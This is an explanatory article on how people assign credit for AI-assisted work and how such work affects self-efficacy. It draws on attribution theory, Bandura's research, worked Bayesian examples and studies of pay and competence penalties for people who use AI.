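# Who gets credit for work done with AI, and what it does to self-efficacy

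## What credit, self-efficacy and mastery mean

Colleagues and employers who praise, pay or promote someone for work done with an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to judge how much of the result to credit to that person. The person makes the same judgement, often without much thought, and it may change what they believe they could do without the system. Research on the subject draws on two older branches of psychology: attribution theory, which is about how people explain successes and failures, and self-efficacy theory, which is about what people believe they are capable of. Most of the systems are generative, meaning they produce text, computer code or images on request.

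An analyst at an insurance company has to report on why claims rose last year. The analyst could write the report alone. A second option is collaborative use, in which a person adds ideas, drafts or revisions of their own. For example, the analyst could write a draft, have AI refine it and keep only some of the changes. A third is passive use, in which the analyst gives AI the question and the data and hands in what it wrote with little or no change. If all three reports are equally good, a manager who sees only the finished document cannot tell how the analyst produced it.

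The analyst who wrote alone deserves nearly all the credit. For the refined draft, the split depends on details the document does not show, such as whether the explanation for the rise in claims was already in the draft or came from the AI. The analyst who accepted the AI's text did little of the analysis, but deserves some credit for choosing to trust the text and being accountable for its mistakes.

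The analyst also learns something different from each route. An analyst who writes alone gets direct evidence that they can write such a report. One who refines a draft with AI gets evidence of how well they draft, but less clear evidence of whether they could have reached the final standard unaided. One who accepts the AI's text learns that AI can produce such a report, but almost nothing about whether they could.

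### Credit and causal attribution

Credit is the share of a success that someone assigns to a person or to an AI system. The everyday word covers causal contribution, which is how far the person's own thinking and work brought the result about; public acknowledgement, such as being named on the report or thanked in a meeting; and reward, such as a bonus, a grade or a promotion. These three often don't match. An analyst who accepted the AI's text may get the thanks and the bonus despite contributing little, and an analyst who wrote every word may get neither if the manager suspects AI use. An AI system can do most of the work and be named in the acknowledgements, but it doesn't receive a bonus. Credit is also distinct from psychological ownership, which is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own.

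Psychologists have studied causal contribution most closely, under the name causal attribution, which means a person's explanation of why something turned out as it did. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) reviewed ten studies of how people explained successes and failures, and found that they named ability and effort most often. He then sorted causes along three dimensions. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, stability is whether it will still be there next time, and controllability is whether anyone can change it at will. A gift for analysis is internal, stable and beyond the analyst's control. An extra weekend of work is internal, temporary and controllable, and a lucky find in the data is external and temporary.

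In Weiner's theory, each dimension has its own consequences. Stability determines expectations, so people who attribute a success to a lasting cause become more confident of repeating it, whether that cause is in themselves or outside them. Locus determines pride, which people feel in successes they attribute to themselves. Weiner borrows an example from Kant, that everyone at the table may enjoy the meal but only the cook can be proud of it. Controllability affects how people react to one another's failures. They tend to be angry with someone who did not try and to pity someone who could not have done better.

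Weiner's scheme long predates generative AI and has no obvious category for it. The nearest match is help from another person. A table in *Attribution Theory*, an open textbook entry, classes a teacher's influence as external, stable and uncontrollable. AI help also looks external, and it looks stable as long as the employer pays for the subscription, but the analyst controls when and how to use it. If the analyst sees AI help as an external and stable cause, Weiner's principles imply that the analyst will be confident the next report will also go well but take little pride in this one.

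But Weiner stressed that, although the dimensions are fixed, people can place the same cause differently on them. One person regards luck as a passing event, another as a lasting personal trait. The same textbook table lists strategy as internal and controllable. An analyst who thinks of using AI as a strategy they chose and have become good at can therefore claim a success that another analyst would credit to the tool. Much of the disagreement over who deserves credit for AI-assisted work comes from how people classify AI.

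People also tend to take responsibility for good outcomes and blame bad ones on something outside themselves, which is called the self-serving bias. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of workers who put a promotion down to hard work and skill, but blame an unfair boss when they are denied one. The bias comes partly from vanity and partly from expectations. People usually expect to succeed because they have planned and worked for it, so when they do, they see nothing to explain and credit their own ability and effort. Failure surprises them, so they look for a cause and tend to find it elsewhere.

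The bias varies with the person and the audience. It is weaker in Eastern than in Western cultures and among people who are depressed or have low self-esteem. In one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they expected the whole group to see them. The analyst may therefore tell the manager something different about the AI's share than he or she privately believes. If the bias applies to work with AI, people would credit themselves when the joint work goes well and blame the system when it goes badly. This is an extrapolation, because the review dates from 2008 and most of its examples involve people explaining their own results in exams, sport or driving, not the results of work done with a helper.

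### Self-efficacy and its four sources

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular kind of task. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who introduced the idea, defined it in *Self-efficacy* (1977) as the conviction that one can "successfully execute the behavior required to produce the outcomes". He distinguished it from the belief that the behaviour will lead to those outcomes. The analyst may be certain that an excellent report would lead to promotion but doubt that they can write one.

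Bandura traced these beliefs to four sources of information.

- **Mastery experience** is succeeding at a demanding task oneself. Bandura considered it the most influential source because it is direct evidence. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially early on. An easy success tells people nothing new about themselves, whereas a setback that they overcome by persisting can leave them sturdier than before.
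- **Watching others** works by comparison: if a colleague can do this, perhaps I can. In the studies that Bandura reviewed, people with phobias gained more from watching someone struggle and succeed than from watching an expert do it with ease.
- **Persuasion** is being told that one can do it. It is cheap and common, but the first real failure easily undoes it.
- **Bodily and emotional state** matters because people read their own nerves as a sign of how well they will cope. An analyst whose heart races at a blank page may take that as proof of not being up to the job.

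Some later accounts add imagined success as a fifth source of self-efficacy. It is hard to say whether a good result from AI-assisted work counts as mastery experience, because Bandura expected a success to build more self-efficacy when people credit it to their skill than when they credit it to special outside aids.

The belief affects how people respond to obstacles. Bandura's *Social cognitive theory* (1999) describes how people who doubt their capabilities slacken, give up or settle for mediocre solutions, while people who trust their capabilities try harder and look for a better method. Researchers call this willingness to keep working at a hard task persistence, and often measure it by how seldom people skip a problem or give up. The same paper discusses "proxy agency", in which people leave things to intermediaries. Some do so because they have no direct influence over the matter.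 Others could act for themselves but do not want to spend the long hours needed to build the knowledge and skill. Bandura had human intermediaries in mind, but the description fits the analyst who accepts the AI's report fairly well.

What people credit for a success affects their self-efficacy, and their self-efficacy affects how they explain successes and failures. According to Bandura, confident people blame a failure on too little effort or a poor strategy, while unconfident people blame it on low ability. So if a survey finds that people who credit themselves more also feel more capable, it doesn't show which came first.

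### Self-esteem, skill and confidence with AI

Self-esteem is one of three related ideas that are easy to mistake for self-efficacy. In their introductory text *Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Kleiman explain it as how much people like themselves and think themselves worthwhile. An analyst may have high self-esteem but no confidence in their ability to do statistics.

Skill is what a person can actually do. Bandura wrote that expectation alone does not produce a good performance from someone who lacks the abilities a task requires. But among people of similar skill, those who believe more strongly in their ability tend to do better. Maddux and Kleiman describe a 1984 study of schoolwork in mathematics in which students of average ability solved about 25% of a set of difficult problems if their self-efficacy was weak and about 45% if it was strong. Among students of above-average ability, the figures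 were about 65% and 75%. Maddux and Kleiman treat the gap as an effect of confidence, but the study compared students who already differed in confidence, so other differences between them, such as earlier teaching, may explain part of it.

AI self-efficacy is the belief that one can use AI tools well. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines it for students as the belief that they can use such tools effectively to reach academic goals. AI self-efficacy can rise while self-efficacy for unassisted work falls. An analyst who hands in AI-written reports for a year may become very sure of getting a good report from AI and steadily less sure of writing one without it.

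### How researchers measure them

The table sets out the main quantities as they apply to the analyst.

| Quantity | Question for the analyst | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | How far did ability, effort, luck or help produce this result? | How the analyst divides a bonus between contributors |
| Self-efficacy | How sure are you that you could write the next report without AI? | Whether the analyst takes on hard reports without AI, and keeps going |
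| AI self-efficacy | How sure are you that you could get a good report out of AI? | Whether the analyst takes on hard reports with AI |
| Skill | None: self-ratings are no substitute for a test | The quality of a report written without AI |

Bandura's 1977 paper shows how to combine a questionnaire with a behavioural test. The participants were adults with a severe fear of snakes. Some worked up to handling a boa constrictor with a therapist's help, some only watched the therapist do it, and some at first had no treatment. Each participant then privately marked which of 18 increasingly threatening tasks they thought they could do, and rated their certainty on a 100-point scale. After that they attempted the tasks with other snakes. Belief matched behaviour on 89% of tasks among those who had handled the snake and on 86% among those who had only watched. On tasks that participants had never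 managed before treatment, the match was still 82% and 79%, respectively.

The experiment also showed that having succeeded at a task is different from believing that one can succeed, a distinction that matters for work with AI. Everyone who completed the hands-on treatment had performed all of the tasks during it, but not everyone finished fully confident. Full confidence was the better predictor of full success with an unfamiliar kind of snake. Predictions based on it were wrong 24% of the time, compared with 52% for predictions based on the earlier performance. Confidence matched performance closely partly because all the participants were physically able to touch a snake. Bandura noted that skill and incentives would also matter where people differ more in ability. They do in writing and programming, so the match between belief and performance, known as calibration, may be much poorer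 there.

Most research on AI relies on questionnaires alone, so what it measures depends on their wording. *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* used the item "I believe that I can achieve satisfactory academic performance through my own efforts", which suggests unaided work. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025), a study of employees, also has items headed "Self-Efficacy", but several begin "I could complete a job or task using AI if" and add conditions such as having nobody around to give instructions. A high score on those items isn't evidence that someone is confident working alone. Agreement with an item from an older questionnaire, such as "I can write a good essay", may also mean something different now than it did in 2019, because a student may be counting on a chatbot's help.

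Scales for AI self-efficacy can also include items that aren't about capability. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* used nine items from a longer published scale. One is about capability: whether respondents "find it easy to make AI technology/products perform the actions I want". But five of the nine are about feeling comfortable with AI, and people can feel comfortable with a tool they use badly.

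Some researchers ask about each kind of confidence separately. In *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course*, Schotter, Kawas and colleagues (2025) gave students established questionnaires for creative media work and for writing, and wrote their own questions about using AI because no validated ones existed. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) describes a survey in which Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers how confident they were in doing the task without AI, in the AI itself, and in judging its output. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. A single question about "confidence when working with AI" would have hidden this difference.

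A stated preference for working alone is also weak evidence that someone will do so. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) asked one group whether they would prefer to complete a task independently or with an AI model, and recorded whether another group, doing the tasks, used AI at least once. Its main finding is that people underestimate the rate of AI use.

### How the tools have changed

These studies involve different kinds of AI. In 2023 the typical assistant was a chatbot that drafted text or short pieces of code, and the user had to ask for each piece, check it and fit it into the whole. By late 2026 the leading systems work as agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A paper's publication date can make the AI it studied seem newer than it was. Schotter and colleagues' paper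 came out in 2025, but the course it describes ran in the autumn of 2023.

People had to do part of the work themselves when they used older AI tools. An analyst using a chatbot to write a report in 2023 still had to find the data, break the job into questions and repair the gaps, and could fairly take some credit and learn something from the work. An agent can now do most of those steps itself, so "accepting what AI wrote" covers a much larger share of the work than it did in the early experiments. Confidence in using AI now means confidence in specifying a long job and judging the result, rather than in wording a good request. The older studies are still useful for understanding how people reason about help and ability, but their figures for how much credit people keep or how much confidence they gain apply only to the tools of that time.

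## What theory and early experiments say about success with help

In Bandura's theory, success is the strongest of the four sources of self-efficacy, but he predicted that it would raise self-efficacy less in people who credit it to help. An analyst who produces a good report with AI might therefore gain confidence from it, but less if they credit the AI. Bandura made this prediction in 1977 about help from therapists, and the first experiments on it used classroom hints and simple computer programs.

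### Why help should make a success count for less

Bandura wrote in the 1977 paper that successes raise self-efficacy more if they are "perceived as resulting from skill than from fortuitous or special external aids". The more extensive the aids, the more likely people are to attribute the result to something outside themselves. Similarly, failure lowers self-efficacy more when people blame their ability than when they blame unusual circumstances.

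*Self-Efficacy and Academic Motivation* (Schunk, 1991) lists help as one of several factors people weigh when judging what they can do, along with the difficulty of the task, the effort spent, perceived ability and the pattern of earlier successes and failures. Students who succeed only by working very hard tend to judge themselves less capable than students who succeed with ease. Success on an easy task adds little to self-efficacy, as Bandura also held.

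AI changes how much help people get, how difficult a task is and how much effort it takes, and these changes don't all affect confidence in the same way. An analyst who notices how much the AI did, or how easy it made the job, should gain little confidence from succeeding. But an analyst who finishes a week's work in an hour may see the speed as a sign of talent, particularly after forgetting that it came from the AI. The theory therefore makes a clear prediction only for people who notice the help and take it into account.

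Bandura was mainly worried about people who had become more competent but wrongly credited their circumstances for their success. With AI, people can also make the opposite mistake of crediting their own ability, because they can produce excellent work without becoming more competent.

Help also makes success more frequent. A child with training wheels can ride a bicycle many more times without falling, and may grow more confident as a result. Even if each assisted success adds less confidence than an unaided one, many assisted successes could add more than a few unaided ones.

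### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how large the discount should be. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 0.5 chance that they are able to write a good claims report without AI. Working alone, able people succeed 80% of the time and others 20%. After one success alone, the analyst's belief should rise to:

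(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80

With AI, able people succeed 95% of the time and others 90%. After one success with AI, the belief should be:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

| How the analyst works | Success rate of able people | Success rate of others | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| With AI | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |

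For example, if half of 1,000 analysts are able, and 475 of the able analysts and 450 of the others write a good report using AI, a reader can infer almost nothing about an analyst's ability from a good report. Only 75 analysts fail, and 50 of them are not able, so a failure is more informative than a success.

The size of the discount depends on the ratio between the two success rates, which is four to one for unaided work and barely more than one to one with AI. If each report were an independent test, the analyst would need 26 AI-assisted successes in a row to gain as much confidence as from one unaided success. With a weaker assistant that left most of the analysis to the analyst, the success rates might be 85% and 40%, and one success would raise the belief to 0.68.

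An analyst who ignores the AI's part will treat the assisted success as an unaided one and end up with a belief of 0.80 instead of 0.51. After three such successes, the belief will be above 0.98 instead of about 0.54. Ignoring the AI also makes the analyst too pessimistic after a failure, because the belief falls to 0.20 instead of 0.33. If a strong self-serving bias led the analyst to blame the AI for every failure, the belief would rise after every success and never fall.

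An employer judging the analyst has to make the same inference. If the employer knows that the analyst used AI, a good report should raise the employer's belief that the analyst is able only to 0.51. If the employer doesn't know, and thinks that able and less able analysts each had a 50% chance of using it, the figure is about 0.61. That is too high for an analyst who used AI and too low for one who worked alone, for whom it should be 0.80. So people can get less credit for work they did themselves simply because AI was available.

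The example assumes that people know the success rates, but an analyst who has always used AI has little idea how often less able colleagues succeed with it. It also treats ability as fixed, although people may learn something from doing the work with help.

### How therapists used help and then withdrew it

Some psychologists in the 1970s concluded that people "must labor unaided", or with help so discreet they hardly notice it, to become convinced of their own competence. Bandura disagreed, because one of the most effective treatments for phobias used a lot of help.

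In this treatment, called participant modelling, the therapist first handles the snake while the client watches. The client then works through a series of tasks, starting with the least frightening and with brief contact. The therapist may do a task with the client, add protection against whatever the client fears will happen, or begin with a milder version of the threat. As the client improves, the therapist withdraws these aids until the client can cope without them. Finally, the client spends time facing the threat independently.

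The last step addresses two doubts that can remain after clients succeed with help. Clients may think they managed only because of the therapist. They may also learn to be bold where they feel protected but stay just as unsure of themselves everywhere else. A success without help counts against both doubts, and in the worked example this kind of success raises the belief to 0.80.

*Generalizing change through participant modeling with self-directed mastery* (Bandura, Jeffery and Gajdos, 1975) tested this last step on adults with phobias. Some received only the guided treatment, while others also spent a brief period coping independently afterward. Those who coped independently lost more of their fear, felt more competent, and were less afraid of threats the treatment hadn't covered.

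The experiment supports adding independent practice, but it doesn't prove that independence made the difference, because people who went on to practise alone also had more contact with what they feared. Bandura listed this extra contact among the reasons the step works. In 1977 he wrote that independent successes are more convincing the more varied their circumstances, but he and his colleagues had earlier found that practising alone with a familiar threat built a stronger sense of competence than practising with varied ones.

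A manager could copy the procedure by having the analyst write the first few reports with AI, the next few with AI only checking the statistics, and then some with no AI at all. One unaided report a year would probably not be enough. Bandura expected confidence to stay fragile in clients who had little contact with the feared object after treatment, so a few bad experiences could bring the fear back.

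The comparison with therapy is limited because a therapist plans from the start to withdraw the help, whereas an employer who pays for an AI system usually wants people to keep using it. The clients were also held back mainly by fear rather than a lack of skill. Taking the AI away won't teach an analyst who never learned to tell a rise in the number of claims from a rise in their average cost. The analyst's first unaided report may then go badly and lower their confidence, perhaps with good reason.

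### Help as a sign of low ability

Discounting makes a success weaker evidence of ability. Receiving help can also suggest low ability, because people often help those they think can't manage alone.

Graham and Barker showed in 1990 that children already reason this way. The children watched a teacher give one boy a hint on a maths problem and walk past another. Six-year-olds thought the boy who got the hint was less smart, though younger children did not. The experiment used only boys and only maths, and the children may have been reacting to the teacher's attention rather than the hint. Later experiments found the same inference in children as young as four. Sierksma and Shutts (2025), in *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood*, add that young children know other people draw this conclusion too.

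*Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports three experiments with 619 children aged seven to nine in the Netherlands. Across the experiments, children who got help felt less competent and liked the task less than those who got none, although the differences were modest. In the first experiment, children solved six puzzles on a laptop, and the program told every child that three of the answers were right. Each child then learned that a researcher had decided they needed the correct answer to the seventh puzzle, a hint, or no help, but the program had actually assigned the help at random.

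A hint lowered the children's sense of competence about as much as the full answer did. Discounting alone would predict a smaller drop after a hint, because the child still has to solve the puzzle. The children were probably reacting to the researcher's judgement that they needed help, which was the same in both cases.

When a company gives all its staff an AI system, it doesn't imply that any one of them is struggling. People also usually ask AI for help, and Sierksma and Shutts note that help is especially likely to discourage children when it is intrusive or unrequested. This suggests that using AI should hurt people's view of themselves less than unrequested help from a teacher does. It may still hurt their reputation, because colleagues who believe that weaker analysts rely on AI more will take its use as a sign of weakness, however good the report is.

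### Walsh's experiment with computer prompts

In *The Effects of Performance Aids on Self-Efficacy During Analogical Reasoning*, Walsh (1986) set out to test whether people gain less confidence from a success that they credit to an aid. The therapy studies and the experiments with children did not test this, and Walsh noted that nobody had yet examined it.

Walsh recruited 150 students from education courses at Simon Fraser University in Canada and had them solve verbal analogies on Apple II computers. A typical problem was "sword is to scabbard as gun is to ___", with four choices, including "holster". The computer's hint named only the type of analogy, such as part to whole, so the student still had to find the answer.

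He assigned the students at random to five groups of 30. Two groups could get the hint along with the question, and two could get it only after a wrong answer. In each pair, the program gave the hint automatically to one group and let the other choose whether to see it. The fifth group got no hints. All five groups got feedback during practice, including an explanation of the right answer when they made a mistake.

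Students first saw each of 23 test problems for eight seconds and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were of solving it. They then predicted their total score and took the test. Next, they did four practice rounds of 15 problems, rating their confidence before each round. After each round, students in the four hint groups estimated what percentage of their success was due to the hints. The session ended with a repeat of the first test, without hints, so the final ratings come close to measuring confidence in unassisted work.

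On average, students credited slightly less than 20% of their success to the hints. But the hint groups were no less confident than the control group before the final test, and the timing of the hints and who controlled them made no reliable difference. Students in the hint groups also predicted higher final scores, 17.9 out of 23 compared with 16.5 in the control group. Discounting implies that they would predict lower scores, unless they expected the hints to continue.

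There were traces of discounting during practice. Students who gave the hints more credit in one round tended to be slightly less confident in the next, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.22. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in confidence. Struggling students may also have both relied on the hints and doubted themselves, which could explain the pattern. By the final test, the credit students had given to the hints was not reliably linked to their confidence.

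Walsh concluded that the experiment did not support Bandura's claim. But there are several reasons discounting might not have shown up even if the claim is right.

Most importantly, the hints seem to have been of little use. Students who received them scored no better on the final test than the control group. Walsh suggested that university students could already work out how the words were related, and made mistakes because they didn't know what some of the words meant. If the hints made success no more likely for either strong or weak students, then by Bayes' rule a success with hints is just as good evidence of ability as one without. In that case, the students were right not to lose confidence, but wrong to give the hints as much as 20% of the credit.

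The hints also left nearly all the work to the student. Walsh varied when they appeared and who controlled them, but not how much of the problem they solved, so his experiment can't show whether confidence falls as an aid does more. The finding that a hint and a full answer affected children about equally doesn't answer that question either, because the children had also learned that a researcher thought they needed help. Students in Walsh's experiment got no such message, at least when the program gave hints to everyone in a group.

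A small amount of discounting would have been hard to detect. Across all 150 students, confidence on the 12 problems of the types they had practised rose by about 11 points, from 87 to 98.5 out of 120. If students in the hint groups had discounted that gain by 20%, they would have ended up only about two points lower. Individual ratings typically differed from the average by around 13 points, and the control group had only 30 students. The control group had also received help, in the form of explanations, which further reduced the contrast with the hint groups.

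Practice may have mattered more than hints. The average score on those 12 problems barely changed, from 8.8 to 9.2, but students solved them in about half the time. Students in every group could see themselves getting faster, which may explain much of their new confidence.

Walsh's result is therefore good evidence that people can use a light aid and give it some credit without losing much confidence in themselves. We can infer little from it about a system that writes the whole report, so later experiments with modern AI matter more.

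### Directing a tool as an achievement

The discounting argument assumes that the ability that counts is the ability to work unaided, but someone who directs AI well could object that directing it is a skill too.

Bandura's later work partly supports this view. In his 1999 paper, he describes three forms of human agency: acting directly, getting others to act on one's behalf (proxy agency), and acting as a group. He says that all three rest on a belief that one can make things happen. If the analyst breaks a vague question into parts that an AI agent can handle, notices that the agent has counted reopened claims twice, and sends the work back, the analyst has achieved something and can fairly be proud of it.

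Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, also argued that people who hand over control limit their own efficacy and get "a vulnerable security that rests on the competencies and favors of others". He described a vicious circle in which people who doubt themselves depend more on others, and so get fewer chances to build the skills they lack.

Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this circle. Bandura cites studies in which Miller and her associates led some people to believe they were especially good at coping with a threat and others to believe they were less skilled. Those who thought they were good at it dealt with the threat themselves, while the others readily let someone else do so. This suggests that self-doubt can make people hand over control even when they are no less capable. The studies don't show that people lose skill as a result, which would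 take longer to observe.

Success with AI is therefore mainly evidence of the ability to direct AI. In the worked example, suppose that people who direct AI well produce a good report 90% of the time, and people who direct it badly do so 40% of the time. If the analyst's belief that they direct AI well also starts at 0.5, one good report should raise it to about 0.69. The same report raises their belief that they could have written it alone to only 0.51. On a routine job that AI gets right for almost anyone, a success would be weak evidence of either ability.

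The two abilities overlap, since checking a report takes some of the knowledge needed to write one. The analyst who spotted the double counting showed that they understood the claims data, but not that they could plan and write the whole analysis. Skill in directing AI may be enough for a job where AI is always available and its mistakes are easy to spot. But if the analyst will sometimes have to work without AI, or catch errors that only an experienced analyst would notice, the employer needs evidence from unaided work as well.

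## How others credit and pay people who use AI

Employers usually see only a finished piece of work and know, at most, that AI helped with it, so they seldom have evidence of what its maker can do unaided. To test the effect of knowing that AI helped, researchers show or describe the same work to all participants but tell only some of them that its maker used AI. In most of these experiments, participants who know about the AI pay the maker less, rate them as less competent or trust them less.

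### Pay for the same advertisement

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies of how using AI affects pay, with 3,846 people recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. In the basic scenario, participants imagined running a small business and having paid various graphic designers between $40 and $60 over the year for about an hour's work on a social media ad. A new designer agreed to make an ad and estimated that it would take about an hour. Some participants also read that the designer had asked to use an AI system to assist and that they, as the owner, had agreed. These participants offered the designer less than those who had not read about the AI.

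In other versions of the study, participants consistently paid workers less if they had used AI. In one, participants already had the ad, were satisfied with it and knew that it matched the quality of their other recent ads, and they could give a bonus of up to $50. In another, a web designer had built an impressive page for a new product, and the usual bonus was $50 to $150. Some participants imagined a freelancer and others a permanent employee, and in one study some imagined having worked with the same designer for four years.

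In one version, participants imagined five employees whose productivity had risen slightly, and chose whether to lower, keep or raise their pay. Some participants read that the rise was mainly due to AI tools they had provided. Paying these employees less is harder to call a penalty, because an owner who paid for the tools has a reasonable claim to some of the gain, whatever they think of the staff.

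In a study of 471 people, Kim and colleagues also compared help from AI with help from a person. On average, participants offered $48.6 to a designer who worked alone, $35.3 to one who worked with AI and $53.6 to one who worked with another graphic designer. The offer to the AI user was 27% lower than the offer to the solo designer, and also lower than the $40 that the imagined business had paid its cheapest designers. So people don't deduct pay for every kind of help.

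The wording complicates this comparison. The question was how much participants would pay "them", and a designer who brings in a second designer presumably has to share the money, which could explain why human help raised the offer. The estimate that the designer would make the ad in an hour also came before any mention of AI, so some participants may have expected the AI to shorten the job. The basic scenario avoids this timing problem because its estimate came after the request to use AI. Pay still fell there, although an hour with AI may have sounded like easier work than an hour without it.

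### Does less credit explain the lower pay?

Kim and colleagues' first explanation for the lower pay was that people think AI users deserve less credit. To test this, they ran the basic scenario again with 303 people. After setting the pay, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much credit the designer deserved, how responsible the designer was for the ad and how important the designer's role was. They gave lower ratings to the designer who used AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for the effect on pay.

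This kind of test, called a mediation analysis, multiplies how much AI use lowers the credit rating by how much more people pay for each extra point of credit, with AI use held constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI use lowers credit by 1.5 points and each point goes with $4 more pay. Credit would then account for 1.5 × $4 = $6 of the pay gap. If the whole gap were $10, something else would have to explain the other $4.

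The first number comes from a randomised comparison, but the second is only a correlation. People who have just offered a designer $35 may justify the offer by saying that the designer deserved little credit, in which case pay affects credit and not the reverse. Asking about credit first would remove that problem, though it might also prompt people to consider credit when they otherwise wouldn't have.

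Participants may also pay less and give less credit because they assume that AI made the ad easy to produce. They may pay less because they are buying less labour, and separately give less credit because the designer did less. A client who learns that a claims report now takes two hours instead of ten may well offer the analyst less money without thinking any less of the analyst. The mediation analysis would look much the same whether lower credit reduced the pay or this assumption reduced both.

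Another study, with 281 people, shows that pay also depends on how free the payer feels to cut it. A web designer took on a product page as an extra task and delivered it within three days, exactly as the participant had imagined it. Some participants learned that the designer had used ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The usual bonus was $100, set either by company custom or by the designer's contract. The penalty for using AI was smaller when the bonus was in the contract. The designer had made the page the same way in both cases, so people can keep someone's pay up without being more impressed by their contribution. Freelancers who negotiate each job, by contrast, have little protection if a client decides that AI did the work.

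Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) have since extended the work to 13 studies with 4,956 people and revised the explanation. In *The AI Penalty*, they now attribute the lower pay to perceptions that AI users put in less effort and have less agency, which means being the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. Workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay.

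So the assumption about labour is part of the explanation. But if people paid only for hours, which part of the job the worker kept should not matter much. The result suggests that an analyst who works out why claims rose and has AI write it up would lose less than one who has AI find the reason and then spends just as long polishing the prose. However, keeping the core of the task may also sound like more work, so effort and agency are hard to separate.

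### Real money

People can be careless with imaginary money, so Kim and colleagues also had participants acting as managers set real bonuses for gig workers. When managers divided a dollar between two workers, the AI user got $0.35 on average and the other worker got $0.65. In another comparison, AI users got an average bonus of $2.28, 30% less than the $3.27 others got. The first result probably overstates the penalty for an AI user judged alone, because giving more to one worker meant giving less to the other. Both sums are small, and the managers had no reason to fear losing a good worker, whereas an employer who pays an analyst 30% less than colleagues might soon have to replace that analyst.

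*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants spent their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on a task that others did by their own effort. Thrift could explain some of the earlier results, since people who pay less usually keep more, but it cannot explain this one. The paper attributes the behaviour to a belief that rewards should follow effort. The result therefore supports Kim and colleagues' view that something beyond the price of labour is involved, at least where the task is a test of effort and everyone is competing on the same terms.

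Giving people who used AI a lower score may be accurate when the score is for ability rather than for what they deserve. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), people did a first job with AI available, knowing that a human-resources manager would evaluate them. They later scored 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing the worker's accuracy, from 60 to 90, and how much the worker had used AI. The scorers earned more if their scores matched how many answers those workers got right in a second job. Among equally accurate workers, they gave lower scores to those who had relied more on AI, even though they had just been through such an evaluation themselves.

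As the worked example showed, it can be sound to infer ability from output in this way. The inference would be a mistake only if the AI users then did better in the second job than their scores implied. This defence applies less well to the pay experiments, because a designer's ability to work alone hardly matters to a client who already has a satisfactory ad.

### Laziness, competence and trust

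People judge workers who use AI, as well as their work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on what others think of employees who use AI. The three researchers had described earlier results in a 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*. In the poster's first study, employees expected to look lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, observers did rate AI users worse on all three traits than people who had other help or no help. The other sources of help included a colleague and other software, according to the Fuqua School of Business, where the researchers work.

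Comparing AI with other help matters because any help can make someone look less able, as the experiments with children showed. Using AI also makes people look lazy. Weiner described anger at people who fail because they did not try. People may feel the same anger at someone who seems to have succeeded without trying, which would help explain why some people pay to punish AI users.

These impressions can keep someone from getting a job. In the poster's third study, participants chose whom to hire and had a financial incentive to choose well. Those who did not use AI were less likely to hire people who did. Some of the difference may again reflect inferences about ability, since hiring involves predicting performance, but perceived laziness also helped to explain the choices.

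In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review a piece of Python code instead of judging a described situation. Everyone saw the same code, and only the account of how an engineer had written it differed. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for older workers and for women.

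SHRM's *Quick Hits August 11*, a bulletin from a human-resources association, reports that reviewers marked women down by 13% for using AI and men by 6%. Men who had not adopted AI themselves were the harshest, marking women down by 26%. Reviewers may have already doubted women's technical ability and taken AI use as confirmation, while seeing it in men as a sensible way to save time. The figures fit that explanation but do not test it. The 26% is less certain than the overall 9% because it comes from one part of the sample judging one group of engineers.

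Small differences in competence ratings can decide who gets a promotion when candidates are close, though a 9% lower rating does not mean 9% less pay. Many women and older workers in the research said they avoided AI to protect their reputations. If AI would make them faster, they have to choose between working more slowly and risking their reputations.

Workers who use AI can also lose trust, even when they get credit for the work. A manager may believe that an analyst did most of a report and still worry about what the AI put into it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people that workers who disclosed AI use lost trust because people saw their work as less legitimate, or less in keeping with how such work ought to be done. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference, and rewording it did not prevent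 the loss.

Hiding AI use is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed them than when they disclosed it themselves. Many may still stay quiet because they might not be exposed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst loses 10 points of a manager's trust by disclosing and 15 by being exposed. Staying quiet then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 10/15, or about 67%. An employer who wants honesty has to make exposure more likely, which usually means monitoring people, or reduce the trust people lose by disclosing.

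### Less credit for success, as much blame for failure

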